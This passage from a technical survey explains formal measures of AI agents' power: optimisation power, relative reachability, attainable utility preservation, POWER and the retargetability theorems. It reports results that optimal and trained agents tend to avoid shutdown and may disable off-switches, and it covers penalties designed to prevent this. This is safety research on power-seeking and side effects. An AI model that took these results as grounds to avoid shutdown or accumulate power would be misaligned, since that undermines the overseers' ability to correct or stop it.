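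The measure may be more useful for spotting important moments. In one experiment, the agent had to find a username and password before it could use an administrator's account. Typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.094 bits. The true value cannot be negative, so the second figure also reflects error in the approximation. Song and colleagues acknowledge that more options do not always mean more capability, since one strong job offer can be worth more in a salary negotiation than several poor ones. Their measure cannot distinguish a strong offer from a poor one because it includes no information about which outcomes are better.

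### Scoring an outcome by its rank

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed a measure that starts from the agent's preferences. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky 2008), he asked how small a target an agent had hit when it steered the world towards outcomes it preferred. The answer requires an ordering of the outcomes and a way to measure the size of any set of them, such as counting. We take the share of all possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one the agent achieved, and convert it to bits:

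optimisation power = −log₂ (share of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved).

Suppose an agent achieves the second-best of eight outcomes, with no ties. Counting itself, two of the eight are at least as good, so the share is 1/4 and the agent scores 2 bits. The best outcome scores 3 bits, the fourth-best 1 bit and the worst 0. If the top two outcomes tie, each scores 2 bits. If only one outcome in a million is at least as good as the one achieved, the score is about 19.9 bits.

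Optimisation power needs only ordinal utility. An increasing transformation of the utilities does not change which outcomes are at least as good as a given one, so the score stays the same. We can also compare agents with different orderings without putting their utilities on a common scale, because the score measures how rare it is for an outcome to be at least as good as the one achieved.

The outcomes need not count equally. Yudkowsky also describes the score as the improbability of doing so well without any optimisation. This requires a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome without optimisation. The score for an outcome x is then −log₂ G(x), where G(x) is the default probability of an outcome at least as good as x, as in the earlier notation for stochastic dominance. If the best and second-best of the eight outcomes each have a default probability of 1/32,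 achieving the second-best scores 4 bits. If each has a probability of 1/4, it scores 1 bit.

### Which default?

For a single ordering, changing the default never makes a worse outcome score higher than a better one. But comparisons between agents with different orderings can depend on how we describe the outcomes. Suppose one agent achieves its second-best of eight outcomes and another achieves its third-best. If we count outcomes equally, the first scores 2 bits and the second 1.42. Now suppose we divide the first agent's favourite outcome, which is not among the second agent's top three, into four variants that both agents find equally good. There are now eleven outcomes. The first agent ranks five of them at least as high as the one it achieved, and the second agent still ranks three. The first agent's score falls to 1.14 bits and the second's rises to 1.87, although neither the world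 nor anyone's preferences have changed.

Default probabilities avoid this problem, since the four variants would share the probability of the original outcome. But they require deciding what would happen without optimisation. When a doctor cures a patient, the default could be no treatment or a treatment picked at random. If random treatments usually do harm, the doctor scores more bits against random treatment than against no treatment. If the default gives no chance of doing as well as the doctor did, the score is infinite. The online post *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) criticises the original definition for this kind of vagueness, citing the unclear meaning of "a million random tries".

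Yudkowsky lets the baseline vary with the purpose. A solution that is obvious to a person but very hard for a chimpanzee to find scores few bits if we take a basic level of human intelligence for granted, and many if we compare it with random noise. This is a reasonable way to measure improvement over a baseline, but a score has no meaning until we state which baseline we used.

We also need to know the ordering in advance, because any sequence of 30 coin tosses scores 30 bits for an agent that prefers that sequence to all others. Yudkowsky answers that we should assume such an agent exists only if doing so lets us describe or predict events more briefly, even when we include the description of what the agent wants.

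Even with a known ordering, a high score is not always evidence of an optimiser. A commenter on his post compares the score to a p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one by chance. If we know that any optimiser would achieve at least 100 bits, an outcome of 10 bits is evidence that there isn't one, even though chance would produce a result that good only once in 1,024 tries.

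### Rarity, value and effort

A score in bits measures how rare an outcome is, which can differ greatly from how much it matters. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a single switch determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. If both positions are equally likely by default, saving the world scores 1 bit, the same as making a coin land heads. *How to measure optimisation power* objects that an AI is nothing to fear if its solution is far harder to find than a human's but only slightly better.

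A commenter replied that this is a fact about the problem. If half of all solutions achieve at least 99% of the highest possible value, one bit is enough to get nearly all of that value, and a hundred more add little. The reply is correct, but we need cardinal utilities to know that we are in this situation. Yudkowsky wrote that measuring the optimisation in a plan, rather than an outcome, might require a utility function, and later authors tried to extend his measure in that direction.

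Critics also complained that the definition leaves out time, computing power and the number of attempts. A search that tries every possibility gets the highest score, however long it takes. The 2012 post's author replied that the score already reflects limits on resources, because an AI that runs out of time before it acts achieves nothing. This works for scoring a whole system, including its hardware and deadline, but not for scoring an algorithm on its own, because the same search may fail in ten minutes and succeed in ten years.

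Equal scores also don't mean that two problems were equally hard. One commenter compared subtraction with finding values that make a complicated logical formula true, a problem that no known method always solves quickly. If both tasks are set up so that a random guess has the same chance of success, a pocket calculator scores as highly as a program that could solve a huge range of difficult problems. In the comments on his post, Yudkowsky accepted that his measure does not capture effort. He thought that a measure of how impressive a solution is would have to be more complicated, because what is hard for one kind of search may be easy for another.

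A bigger limitation for measuring power is that the score depends on a single result. If the five rooms in the first section's example count equally, a robot that takes the right passage scores 2.32 bits if it ends up in E and 0 if it ends up in A. An agent can also score through luck alone, since one that picks at random from eight strictly ordered outcomes scores 1.09 bits on average.

### Two robots and a conveyor belt

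Empowerment measures what an agent is able to do, without using its preferences, whereas optimisation power measures how well it did according to a preference ordering. A robot that can reach any of eight rooms starts with an empowerment of 3 bits, whichever room it then enters. With the rooms weighted equally, its optimisation power is also 3 bits when it goes to its favourite room, but 0 when it goes to its least favourite.

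If a conveyor belt carries a robot into its favourite of eight rooms whatever it does, the robot has an empowerment of 0 and an optimisation power of 3 bits. A robot that can reach only its four least favourite rooms has an empowerment of 2 bits, but even its best choice gives only 0.68 bits of optimisation power, because five of the eight rooms are at least as good as the one it gets.

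## From reachable states to average attainable value, 2018–2021

The next measures came from research on side effects, the unwanted changes an agent makes to its surroundings while doing a task. A robot that earns reward only for crossing a room quickly will knock over a vase in its path, and its designers cannot list everything else it should leave intact. Several researchers therefore looked for a general penalty based on how much an action changes what the agent can do afterwards.

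### Losing access to states

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtracted a penalty from the agent's reward at each step:

reward − β·d(current state, baseline state).

The baseline is a state the world could have been in, such as the one that would exist if the agent had done nothing. The function d measures how far the current state departs from the baseline, and the designer chooses β to set how heavily to penalize a departure. With a suitable β, the robot walks around the vase, but a cooking robot still breaks eggs if the reward for an omelette is large enough.

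To define d, the researchers started from the reachability of a state y from a state x:

R(x, y) = max E[γᴺ], taken over all policies,

where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y. R is 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if it can never get there. If γ is 1, R is the highest probability with which the agent can ever reach y.

One possible penalty is 1 − R(current, baseline), which makes the agent pay when it can no longer easily return to the baseline. But this penalty reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as returning is impossible. After breaking one vase, the agent can break a hundred more for free. Krakovna and colleagues instead compared the agent's access to every state:

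d = (1/number of states) · Σₛ max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0).

The relative reachability penalty is the average reduction, across all states, in how easily the agent can reach each one. Each additional vase the agent breaks puts more states out of reach, so the penalty keeps growing.

We can apply the formula to the robot at the entrance from the first section. Suppose it can also wait there, waiting is the baseline, and γ is 1. While it waits, it is sure to be able to reach either the hall or room C, and it is already at the entrance. Its best chances of reaching A, B, D and E are 0.4, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.6, which add up to 2 because the formula uses the best route to each room separately. If the robot enters room C, it loses the entrance, the hall and those four chances, so the penalty is (1 + 1 + 2)/7, or 0.57. If it enters the hall, it loses only the entrance and room C, so the penalty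 is 2/7, or 0.29.

Relative reachability contains no utilities, so, like empowerment, it trivially passes the ordinal test. But like a count of options, it depends on how we describe the world. If we divide room C into five positions between which the robot can move freely, there are eleven states. The penalty is then 6/11 for entering the hall and 4/11 for entering room C, so the comparison reverses. Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving states different weights, perhaps learned from human feedback, because people care about some states much more than others.

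The agent's behaviour still requires more than an ordering. Whether a reward outweighs the penalty depends on the size of the reward.

Krakovna and colleagues also considered penalising a loss of empowerment. But an agent that loses access to one state and gains access to another may have as much empowerment as before, in which case it would not be penalised for the loss. Relative reachability avoids this problem because gaining access to one state does not offset losing access to another.

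### Compared with what?

The choice of baseline can create bad incentives of its own, as experiments in small grid worlds showed. In one, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalized once the sushi is eaten, so it takes the sushi off the belt before the person can eat it.

Another baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted. This removes the incentive to interfere with the meal, but it fails when the agent is rewarded for taking a vase off a belt before it breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase keeps counting as a departure from the baseline, and the agent puts it back on the belt after collecting the reward.

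Krakovna and colleagues recommended comparing each action with doing nothing for one step. The agent is then penalized for each change only once and gains nothing by undoing it. To catch delayed damage, such as when the agent puts a vase on a moving belt, the method also simulates what would follow in both cases if the agent did nothing more.

The researchers trained agents with each combination of baseline and penalty, averaged the results over 20 runs, and scored them from 0 for the unwanted behaviour to 1 for the desired one. Relative reachability scored 0 in the sushi world with the starting-state baseline. In the vase world with the never-acted baseline, it scored 0 when γ was 0.99 but succeeded when γ was 1, because moving the vase off the belt is reversible and so incurs no penalty.

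In a third world, taking the shortest path to the goal pushes a box into a corner, where the agent cannot retrieve it. The simpler penalty, 1 − R, scored 0 with every baseline, and relative reachability scored close to 1. With the single-step baseline, relative reachability did well in all three worlds.

For each penalty, the researchers tried eight values of β and kept the one that scored best by the designers' true preferences, which the agent could not observe. The tests therefore show that a suitable value existed, but a designer without those scores might not have found it. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) describes the baseline, the measure of departure from it and the strength of the penalty as all difficult to choose in practice. Even doing nothing can be a poor baseline. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a car on a winding road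 crashes if its driver does nothing, so a driving agent judged against that baseline would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

### From states to goals

*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) shifted the focus from an agent's ability to reach states to its ability to pursue goals. Designers often give an agent the wrong reward function and correct it later, but the correction is useless if the agent has already broken the equipment it needs. The researchers wanted the agent to remain able to pursue the correct reward function. Since nobody knows that function in advance, they preserved the agent's ability to pursue a set of randomly generated auxiliary reward functions.

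Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the highest value, according to auxiliary reward function i, that the agent can attain after taking action a in state s. The penalty adds up the changes in these values compared with doing nothing:

PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|.

The agent then maximises

task reward − λ·PENALTY(s, a)/SCALE(s), where SCALE(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, nothing),

and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Turner and colleagues called the method attainable utility preservation, or AUP. Relative reachability is roughly the special case with one auxiliary reward function for each state, which pays 1 for reaching that state, and a penalty that counts only losses.

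AUP penalizes gains as well as losses in an agent's ability to pursue goals, because a penalty on losses alone would not discourage the agent from disabling its off-switch. If the agent expects its designers to switch it off, doing nothing will soon leave it unable to pursue almost any goal, so disabling the switch counts as a gain.

The researchers tested AUP in five small grid worlds, using 30 auxiliary reward functions with rewards drawn at random between 0 and 1. The agents in the table planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world, except the one without a penalty, which learned by trial and error.

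| Side effect | AUP | Relative reachability | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | avoided | avoided | caused |
| Bumping into a person | avoided | avoided | caused |
| Disabling the off-switch | avoided | caused | caused |
| Putting a rescued vase back on the belt | avoided | caused | avoided |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | avoided | avoided | avoided |

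AUP did better in this comparison because of its baseline and because it counted gains as well as losses, not because of its auxiliary goals. Relative reachability used the never-acted baseline and counted only losses. When the researchers gave AUP the same baseline, it also put the vase back, and when they made it count only losses, it also disabled the off-switch. They expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used AUP's baseline and counted gains too.

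More surprisingly, AUP needed only five random reward functions as auxiliary goals in the crate world. If an agent's abilities to pursue different goals were unrelated, we would expect to need an enormous number before one happened to protect the crate. Turner and colleagues took the small number as evidence that these abilities tend to rise and fall together.

### A test in larger worlds

Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that come alive or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. Wainwright and Eckersley used it to build SafeLife, a test for side effects. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) noted that relative reachability and AUP needed further research before they could work in large, changing worlds.

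*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks. The agent earned reward for building grey cells in marked areas or for removing red cells. Its reward did not depend on the fragile green patterns nearby. The side-effect score measured how much the final green cells differed from what they would have been without the agent.

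SafeLife has billions of states, and learning the values of many random reward functions would have taken too much experience, so the researchers used just one. They let the agent explore at random for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress each observation into a single number, which served as the auxiliary reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning how much of this reward it could attain from each situation. Finally, it trained on its task with the penalty.

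The table compares AUP with the same training algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects with AUP | Task reward with AUP |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey cells, fewer green patterns | 28% as many | higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% as many | about the same |
| Build grey cells, more green patterns | 63% as many | lower |
| Build grey cells while other cells appear at random | 39% as many | 11% higher |

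Agents given a cruder penalty for every changed cell caused fewer side effects than AUP agents when the task was to remove red cells and when there were more green patterns. But they earned less reward than AUP agents in all four tasks, and usually none when cells appeared at random. Unlike AUP, the cruder penalty was the same for moving a crate whether or not the agent could easily put it back.

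The SafeLife results support AUP as a method more than the theory behind it. With a single auxiliary reward function, the penalty no longer protects the agent's ability to pursue many goals. AUP also did worse with four or eight auxiliary reward functions than with one, although adding more had helped in the small grid worlds. The researchers could not explain this. They also suspected that the penalty happened to guide the agent towards its task, because agents trained with it sometimes learned faster than those trained without it.

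Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, list three remaining limitations of AUP: it requires the best attainable value for every auxiliary goal, has no principled way to choose λ, and doesn't guarantee how often the agent will do harm. Their method keeps the form of the penalty but accepts any scoring function in place of the attainable values.

### Rescaling the auxiliary rewards

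Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli divided by SCALE because the size of the auxiliary rewards is arbitrary. If we multiply all of them by ten, PENALTY and SCALE both grow tenfold, so their ratio stays the same. But if we add a constant to every reward, it cancels out of the differences in PENALTY and still raises SCALE, so the scaled penalty for the same action shrinks. Turner and colleagues showed that neither change affects the ratio if SCALE is itself a penalty, such as the penalty for a mild action. Even then, we have to rescale all the auxiliary functions together, because multiplying only one of them by ten gives that goal ten times its previous weight.

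Besides reweighting goals, an increasing transformation can change what the robot does. Suppose that waiting at the entrance counts as doing nothing, that there is no discounting, and that the robot's only auxiliary goal has the utilities in the upper row of the first section's table. Waiting preserves the gamble on E, which is worth 6, and entering room C leaves the robot with 2, so the ratio is 4/6, or about 0.67. The lower row ranks the rooms in the same order, but there waiting preserves 8.4 and room C is worth 8, so the ratio is 0.4/8.4, or about 0.05. If entering room C gives a task reward of 0.5 and λ is 1, the robot stays out in the first case and enters in the second, so AUP fails the ordinal test.

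### POWER

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) gave a reason for protecting a range of abilities. It modelled an agent that starts with an imperfect reward function and learns its true objective only later. The agent does best by trading off current reward against its ability to achieve a range of future tasks. Kreps's chooser values a flexible menu for much the same reason.

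By then, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, had turned this ability into a measure of its own. They treated each reward function as a possible goal and defined the POWER of a state s as

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V*(s) − R(s)],

where R(s) is the reward in s, V*(s) is the highest value the agent can attain from s, and E averages over a probability distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it already is.

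The factor (1 − γ)/γ gives the reward t steps ahead a weight of (1 − γ)γᵗ⁻¹. These weights add up to 1, so POWER is the average future reward per step that the agent can attain, with earlier steps counting for more. Without the factor, the values would usually grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose the agent can move in one step to any of k states, where it stays for good. Each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. The best plan is always to enter the state with the highest reward, M. The agent earns M at every later step, and the weights add up to 1, so POWER is the average of M.

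All k rewards are below x with probability xᵏ, so M is above x with probability 1 − xᵏ. The average of M is the area under this curve between 0 and 1:

POWER = 1 − 1/(k + 1) = k/(k + 1).

A state that the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2. A choice between two such states gives 2/3, and a choice among three gives 3/4. Each extra option adds less than the one before, and POWER never exceeds 1, whereas empowerment grows without limit as the number of options rises.

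POWER also depends on how long the agent can keep what it chooses. Suppose it can stay where it is or visit one neighbouring state, from which it must return at once. On the next step it gets the better of two rewards, which is 2/3 on average. One step later it is in its starting state whichever it chose, and the average reward there is 1/2. This pattern repeats, so POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ). It falls from 2/3 towards 7/12 as γ rises from 0 to 1, because a more far-sighted agent gives more weight to the steps on which it has no choice.

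### Why not use empowerment?

One of Turner and colleagues' two main objections to empowerment is that we must choose how many steps ahead to look. In one of their small environments, empowerment depends on whether that number is odd or even, so it does not converge as the horizon grows. POWER instead uses the agent's own discount factor, γ, and converges as γ approaches 1.

Their other objection is that empowerment over n steps measures only the agent's control over its state at step n. In two of their environments, the agent passes through an intermediate state on its way to a later one. In the first, its choice of intermediate state restricts where it can go next. In the second, it can choose the two states independently, so it can collect a reward at each even when the first environment would force it to give one up. Empowerment is the same in both environments for every n, but POWER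 is higher in the second when rewards are independent and identically distributed. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that measuring information about whole trajectories might fix this problem.

Average attainable value and empowerment also differ when outcomes are random. In the robot example, each passage from the hall leads to one of two rooms at random. If the rooms' rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the better passage has an expected reward of about 0.62 on average, compared with 2/3 if the robot could choose between two rooms with certainty. Empowerment is 1 bit in both cases, even though the robot in the hall has less control over which room it ends up in.

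### Ability that the agent cannot use

POWER assumes that the agent finds the best policy for every goal. Turner and colleagues point out that one possible policy is to buy the winning lottery ticket, yet it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win the lottery.

The revised measure of power replaces the best policy for each goal with the policy the agent would actually follow. In one example, an agent has an astronomical number of actions and five possible end states, two of which it can reach only by finding one particular action for each. With uniform rewards, the agent scores 1/2 if it acts at random, 3/4 once it has learned how to reach the three easy end states, and 5/6 once it knows how to reach all five. By this measure, an agent can therefore gain power by learning, even if its surroundings don't change.

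The optimal move can also lead to a state with less POWER than the alternative. In another example, when γ is close to 1, one move leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4, from which the agent can reach three end states. Another move leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3, from which it can reach two of those end states sooner. If rewards are independent and uniform, the best of the three end states is one of those two in two thirds of cases, and the second move is then optimal.

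### The spread of rewards and the passage of time

To calculate POWER, we have to choose a distribution of reward functions, and the choice can determine the result. If the only possible reward function gives a reward of 1 for being shut down and 0 otherwise, the shutdown state has the highest possible POWER. Turner and colleagues responded with theorems about what happens when we permute the rewards among states.

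Even if we assume that every strict ordering of the states is equally likely, we still have to choose how far apart the rewards are. Squaring all the uniform rewards preserves the order of the states under every reward function, but lowers the POWER of k lasting end states from k/(k + 1) to k/(k + 2). More end states still mean more POWER, because we have transformed every reward function in the same way. If we transform each function separately, we can reverse that result without changing any of the orderings, for instance by stretching the rewards only in the functions that favour shutdown.

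Some comparisons hold under every relabelling. Suppose one state gives access to all the lasting end states that another does, the agent can reach each of them with certainty and equally soon, and nothing else about the two routes differs. Then the agent's best reward from the first state is at least as high as from the second under every reward function. Foster used the same agreement across orderings to rank menus.

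As in the first section's choice between C now and D a step later, discounting makes the sizes of rewards matter even when nothing happens by chance. The formula for POWER shows why. Suppose that an agent can enter room P and stay there, or pass through room Q for one step and then stay in room T. It ranks T above P and P above Q. After the scaling in the definition of POWER, the first plan is worth P's reward and the second is worth

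(1 − γ)·(reward of Q) + γ·(reward of T).

This equals the expected utility of a lottery that gives T with probability γ and Q otherwise. The agent faces the same choice as in Meir's example, between the middle outcome for certain and a lottery over the best and the worst. An ordering of the three outcomes is not enough to determine which option the agent prefers.

The weights on future steps behave like probabilities, so any plan can be treated as a lottery over the states it visits, even when its path is certain. An ordering of states therefore settles the comparison between two plans only when one lottery stochastically dominates the other. AUP has the same problem, because its attainable values are discounted sums.

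### POWER with several agents

What an agent can achieve often depends on what other agents do. In *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, Jacob Stavrianos defined a player's POWER as the highest expected reward the player could get if everyone else kept their current strategies, averaged over the goals the player might have.

His main theorem concerns constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total. A player's POWER is the reward they would expect if they responded as well as possible to the others, so it is at least the reward they actually expect. The players' POWERs therefore add up to at least that total, and to exactly that total only in a Nash equilibrium, where every player is responding as well as possible for every goal they might have.

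Suppose two players each show heads or tails. The first gets 1 if the coins match, the second gets 1 if they differ, and the loser gets 0. If both always show heads, the first player wins, but the second could win by switching to tails, so each has a POWER of 1 and the sum is 2. If both choose at random with equal probabilities, neither can do better than win half the time, so the sum is 1. The sum is lower in the second case because better play leaves fewer mistakes for the other player to exploit.

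One reader thought this conclusion obvious. Turner replied that he had at first expected the sum to be constant whatever the players did. Stavrianos hoped to extend the result into a general account of when one agent's gain in power is another's loss. But adding the players' POWERs requires a common scale for their rewards, and separate rankings of outcomes for each player do not provide one.

The definition also leaves out the power to influence other players' choices, as Turner acknowledged in the same discussion. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver who tears off the steering wheel has fewer options, but the other driver then has to swerve to avoid a crash.

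Edouard Harris and Simon Suo (2022) studied POWER experimentally in grid worlds. They placed a single agent in a maze with uniformly distributed rewards. With γ at 0.01, which makes the agent very short-sighted, it had the most POWER at junctions and the least at dead ends. When they raised γ to 0.99, POWER concentrated in a few cells near the centre, from which the agent could quickly reach the rest of the maze.

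Harris and Suo then put two agents, representing a human and an AI, on the same grid. To keep the calculation manageable, they assumed that the AI learns far faster than the human. They started with a simple layout, then used a more complicated one in which they also tried barring the agents from occupying the same cell. Even agents whose final goals did not conflict tended, on average, to compete over the states useful for reaching them. This fits the single-agent results, in which a longer planning horizon made fewer positions valuable.

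Harris considered the set-up a useful model of the limiting case in which the AI is far ahead, but not of the period before that. For example, the definition is of little use for analysing two equally matched chess players, because it would require treating one of them as a superintelligent AI.

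## Counting goals by permuting them, 2021–2023

Because POWER depends on the chosen distribution of reward functions, Turner and colleagues also proved theorems that do not depend on a particular distribution. They start with any reward function, reassign its rewards to the states in every possible way, and count how many of the resulting functions make it best to keep options open.

### Six orderings of three outcomes

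In the video game Pac-Man, the title character collects pellets in a maze and dies if a ghost catches him. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) introduces the counting argument with a simplified version of the game. Pac-Man can go left and run into a ghost, or go right and end the game with either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to rank the three outcomes without ties.

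| Best | Middle | Worst | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| ghost | cherry | apple | left |
| ghost | apple | cherry | left |
| cherry | ghost | apple | right |
| cherry | apple | ghost | right |
| apple | ghost | cherry | right |
| apple | cherry | ghost | right |

These orderings form an orbit, the set of all orderings we can get from one of them by permuting the outcomes. Going right is best in four of the six. Utility functions have orbits too. If the best outcome is worth 10, the middle one 5 and the worst 0, permuting these values among the outcomes gives six utility functions, one for each row.

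Now suppose one branch leads to k outcomes and another to m, and the agent can choose freely within a branch. The better branch is the one that contains the best of all k + m outcomes. Each outcome comes first in (k + m − 1)! orderings, because the others can follow it in any order. The first branch is therefore better in k·(k + m − 1)! of the (k + m)! orderings, or k/(k + m) of them. With two outcomes against one, this share is 2/3, and with 99 against one, it is 99%.

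The result still holds when outcomes tie. If two of Pac-Man's outcomes tie for best, the orbit has only three orderings. Going right is strictly better when the two fruits tie for best, and the two moves are equally good in the other two orderings.

This count passes the ordinal test because it depends only on which branch is better under each ordering. We can relabel the utilities in each row separately without changing the count. POWER also depends on how much better the branch is. Turner and colleagues compare this difference to the one between a median and a mean.

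The share of orderings that favour an action depends on how finely we divide the outcomes, as the earlier counts of options did. If we distinguish four ways for Pac-Man to die on the left, the share that favours going right falls from 2/3 to 1/3.

### Environments that contain copies

An agent in an MDP keeps collecting rewards, so its success may depend on more than one final outcome. Turner and colleagues' main theorem concerns agents that maximise their average reward per step over unlimited time. Such an agent's success depends only on the share of its time that it eventually spends in each state, not on the rewards it collects along the way.

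The theorem compares two sets of these long-run patterns, D and D′. D must contain a copy of D′, meaning that swapping states in pairs can turn every pattern in D′ into a pattern in D. The states in D and D′ must also not appear in any other pattern that could be best for the agent. If both conditions hold, the orbit of every reward function contains at least as many functions that make only D optimal as functions that make only D′ optimal.

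This holds because exchanging the rewards of the paired states turns any reward function that favours D′ into one that favours D. Exchanging them again restores the original, so two different functions can never turn into the same one. Each function that favours D′ therefore has its own partner that favours D.

Suppose an agent must enter the left or the right wing of a building and cannot come back. On the left, it can stay in room L or alternate between L and room M, but it cannot stay in M. On the right, it can stay in room R, stay in room S, or alternate between them. If we exchange L with R and M with S, everything the agent can do on the left becomes something it can do on the right, so the right wing contains a copy of the left wing.

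There are 24 strict orderings of the four rooms. The right wing is better in the 12 that have R or S on top. The left wing is better in the six that have L on top, and in the two that have M first and L second. In the other four, M is best but L is worse than at least one room on the right, so the better wing depends on whether M makes up for the time spent in L. With rewards of 10, 2, 1 and 0 from best to worst, M does make up for it, and each wing is better in 12 orderings. With 10, 9, 2 and 0, it does not, and the right wing is better in 16 orderings and the left in 8. The theorem's guarantee holds in both cases, but the orderings alone do not determine the size of the majority.

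The theorem implies that agents maximising average reward tend not to settle in any one particular state if they could settle in others instead. These agents therefore tend to avoid shutdown, because an agent cannot leave a shutdown state. In the full game of Pac-Man, for example, a player who runs into a nearby ghost gets only a "game over" screen, while surviving gives access to thousands of other long-run patterns.

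Turner and colleagues also proved a result for agents that discount later rewards, but its conditions are harder to meet. The options that follow one action must include a copy of the options that follow the other, with the same timing. The agent must also have no other way to reach the states involved.

These first theorems guarantee only that at least as many functions in each orbit favour the larger set as the smaller one, however many copies of the smaller set the larger one contains. Turner and Tadepalli proved that if it contains n copies that do not interfere with one another, at least n times as many functions favour the larger set. This bound can still be lower than the true share. A set of three certain outcomes beats a set of two in 3/5 of all strict orderings, but the theorem guarantees only half, because a set of three contains only one separate copy of a set of two.

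### Redirecting a decision procedure

In the Pac-Man example, an agent that always picks the worst outcome ends up with a fruit in four of the six orderings, just like an agent that always picks the best. The count depends on our being able to change the agent's choice by changing its utility function.

Turner and Tadepalli consider any procedure that takes a parameter, such as a utility function, and selects outcomes with certain probabilities. They call the procedure retargetable from a set A to a set B if there are n permutations that meet three conditions:

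- Whenever a parameter makes A more likely than B, each of the permutations turns it into one that makes B more likely than A.
- The permuted parameters are among those we consider possible.
- Two different permutations never produce the same parameter, even if we apply them to different starting parameters.

Each parameter that favours A then has n parameters of its own that favour B, so every orbit has at least n times as many parameters that favour B as favour A.

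The theorem covers every procedure whose choices depend only on the expected utilities of the options, as long as B contains n copies of A and the permutations leave the full set of options unchanged. One such procedure is to pick at random among all outcomes the agent considers good enough. If Pac-Man accepts his two favourite outcomes, he always gets a fruit when the ghost ranks last, which happens in two of the six orderings. In the other four, he is equally likely to choose the ghost or a fruit, so the ghost is never the more likely choice.

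Another agent chooses each outcome with a probability proportional to e raised to its utility. These probabilities depend on the utility numbers, but when the outcomes are certain, the agent is more likely to choose a fruit than the ghost in at least four of the six orderings, whatever the numbers are. This is because at least one fruit ranks above the ghost in four of the orderings, and that fruit alone is then more likely to be chosen than the ghost.

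A procedure that always chooses the ghost is not retargetable, because its choice ignores the parameter. Choosing an outcome at random is retargetable, but it is different from acting at random. A Pac-Man that picks a random final outcome and then plans how to reach it will usually have to avoid the ghost first, while one that presses random buttons will probably die early.

Turner and Tadepalli apply their theory to the adventure game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player starts with five possible actions, one of which is to go down a ladder. If the reward depends only on the first action, one of the other four is best in 4/5 of strict orderings. But if the player will die unless he goes down, and the reward depends on what is on the screen after 1,000 steps, going down is best in most orderings, because he can reach most of the possible screens only by surviving. The typical behaviour therefore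 depends on whether we permute the rewards of actions or of final results.

A player who leaves the first room can end up on far more screens after 1,000 steps than one who stays, so leaving is optimal for most rewards based on the final screen. But a learning algorithm may not learn to leave. DQN, an early algorithm that learns to play video games with a neural network, never got out of the first room. No reward for items elsewhere could change its behaviour, so it was not retargetable in this sense.

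An algorithm that can explore a few more rooms might find a sword. Suppose the agent earns a fixed positive reward for each kind of item it holds at the end. If it stays with the key because the key is worth more than the sword, swapping the two rewards will make it go and get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better learning algorithms will generally be easier to redirect, and so more prone to seek power. They analyze the game mathematically and do not run new training experiments.

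### Goals that fit the training

Training favours goals that explain the behaviour it rewarded, rather than picking one at random from all possible goals. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, asked whether agents still tend to avoid shutdown when their goals are selected this way.

They considered all reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training is optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin, which is always at the end of the level during training. Its behaviour fits both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

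Krakovna and Kramar then imagined that the agent enters a new state from which it cannot return to any state it visited in training. It can shut down, which gives it the reward of the shutdown state once, or carry on. Permuting the rewards of the new states does not change which actions were optimal in training, so the permuted reward functions still fit the training.

Suppose the agent can keep returning to some state x, and let V be the expected number of visits, with later visits discounted. If no reward is negative, carrying on is worth at least V times the reward of x. If V is greater than 1, shutting down can be optimal only if its reward is higher than x's. Swapping the two rewards then makes carrying on better than shutting down.

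If there are n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in the set make it optimal to avoid shutdown. With nine, the share is at least 90%. The number of states that qualify depends on the discount factor, γ. A state that the agent reaches on the tenth step and never leaves has a V of γ⁹/(1 − γ), which is about 3.9 if γ is 0.9 and about 0.004 if γ is 0.5.

This bound depends on little more than an ordering. If all rewards are positive, shutdown can be optimal only when it ranks above all n states, which happens in 1/(n + 1) of the strict orderings of these states and shutdown. This holds whatever the exact numbers are, even if some transitions are random. But the rewards must not be negative, and an ordering has no zero point. If we subtract the same large number from every reward, the ordering stays the same, but an agent that carries on now receives a negative reward at every step,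 so it may prefer to shut down.

### Preferences over lotteries

Turner also argued that the theorems apply to preferences as well as to utility functions. He considered preferences over lotteries that satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. AI researchers often call such preferences coherent.

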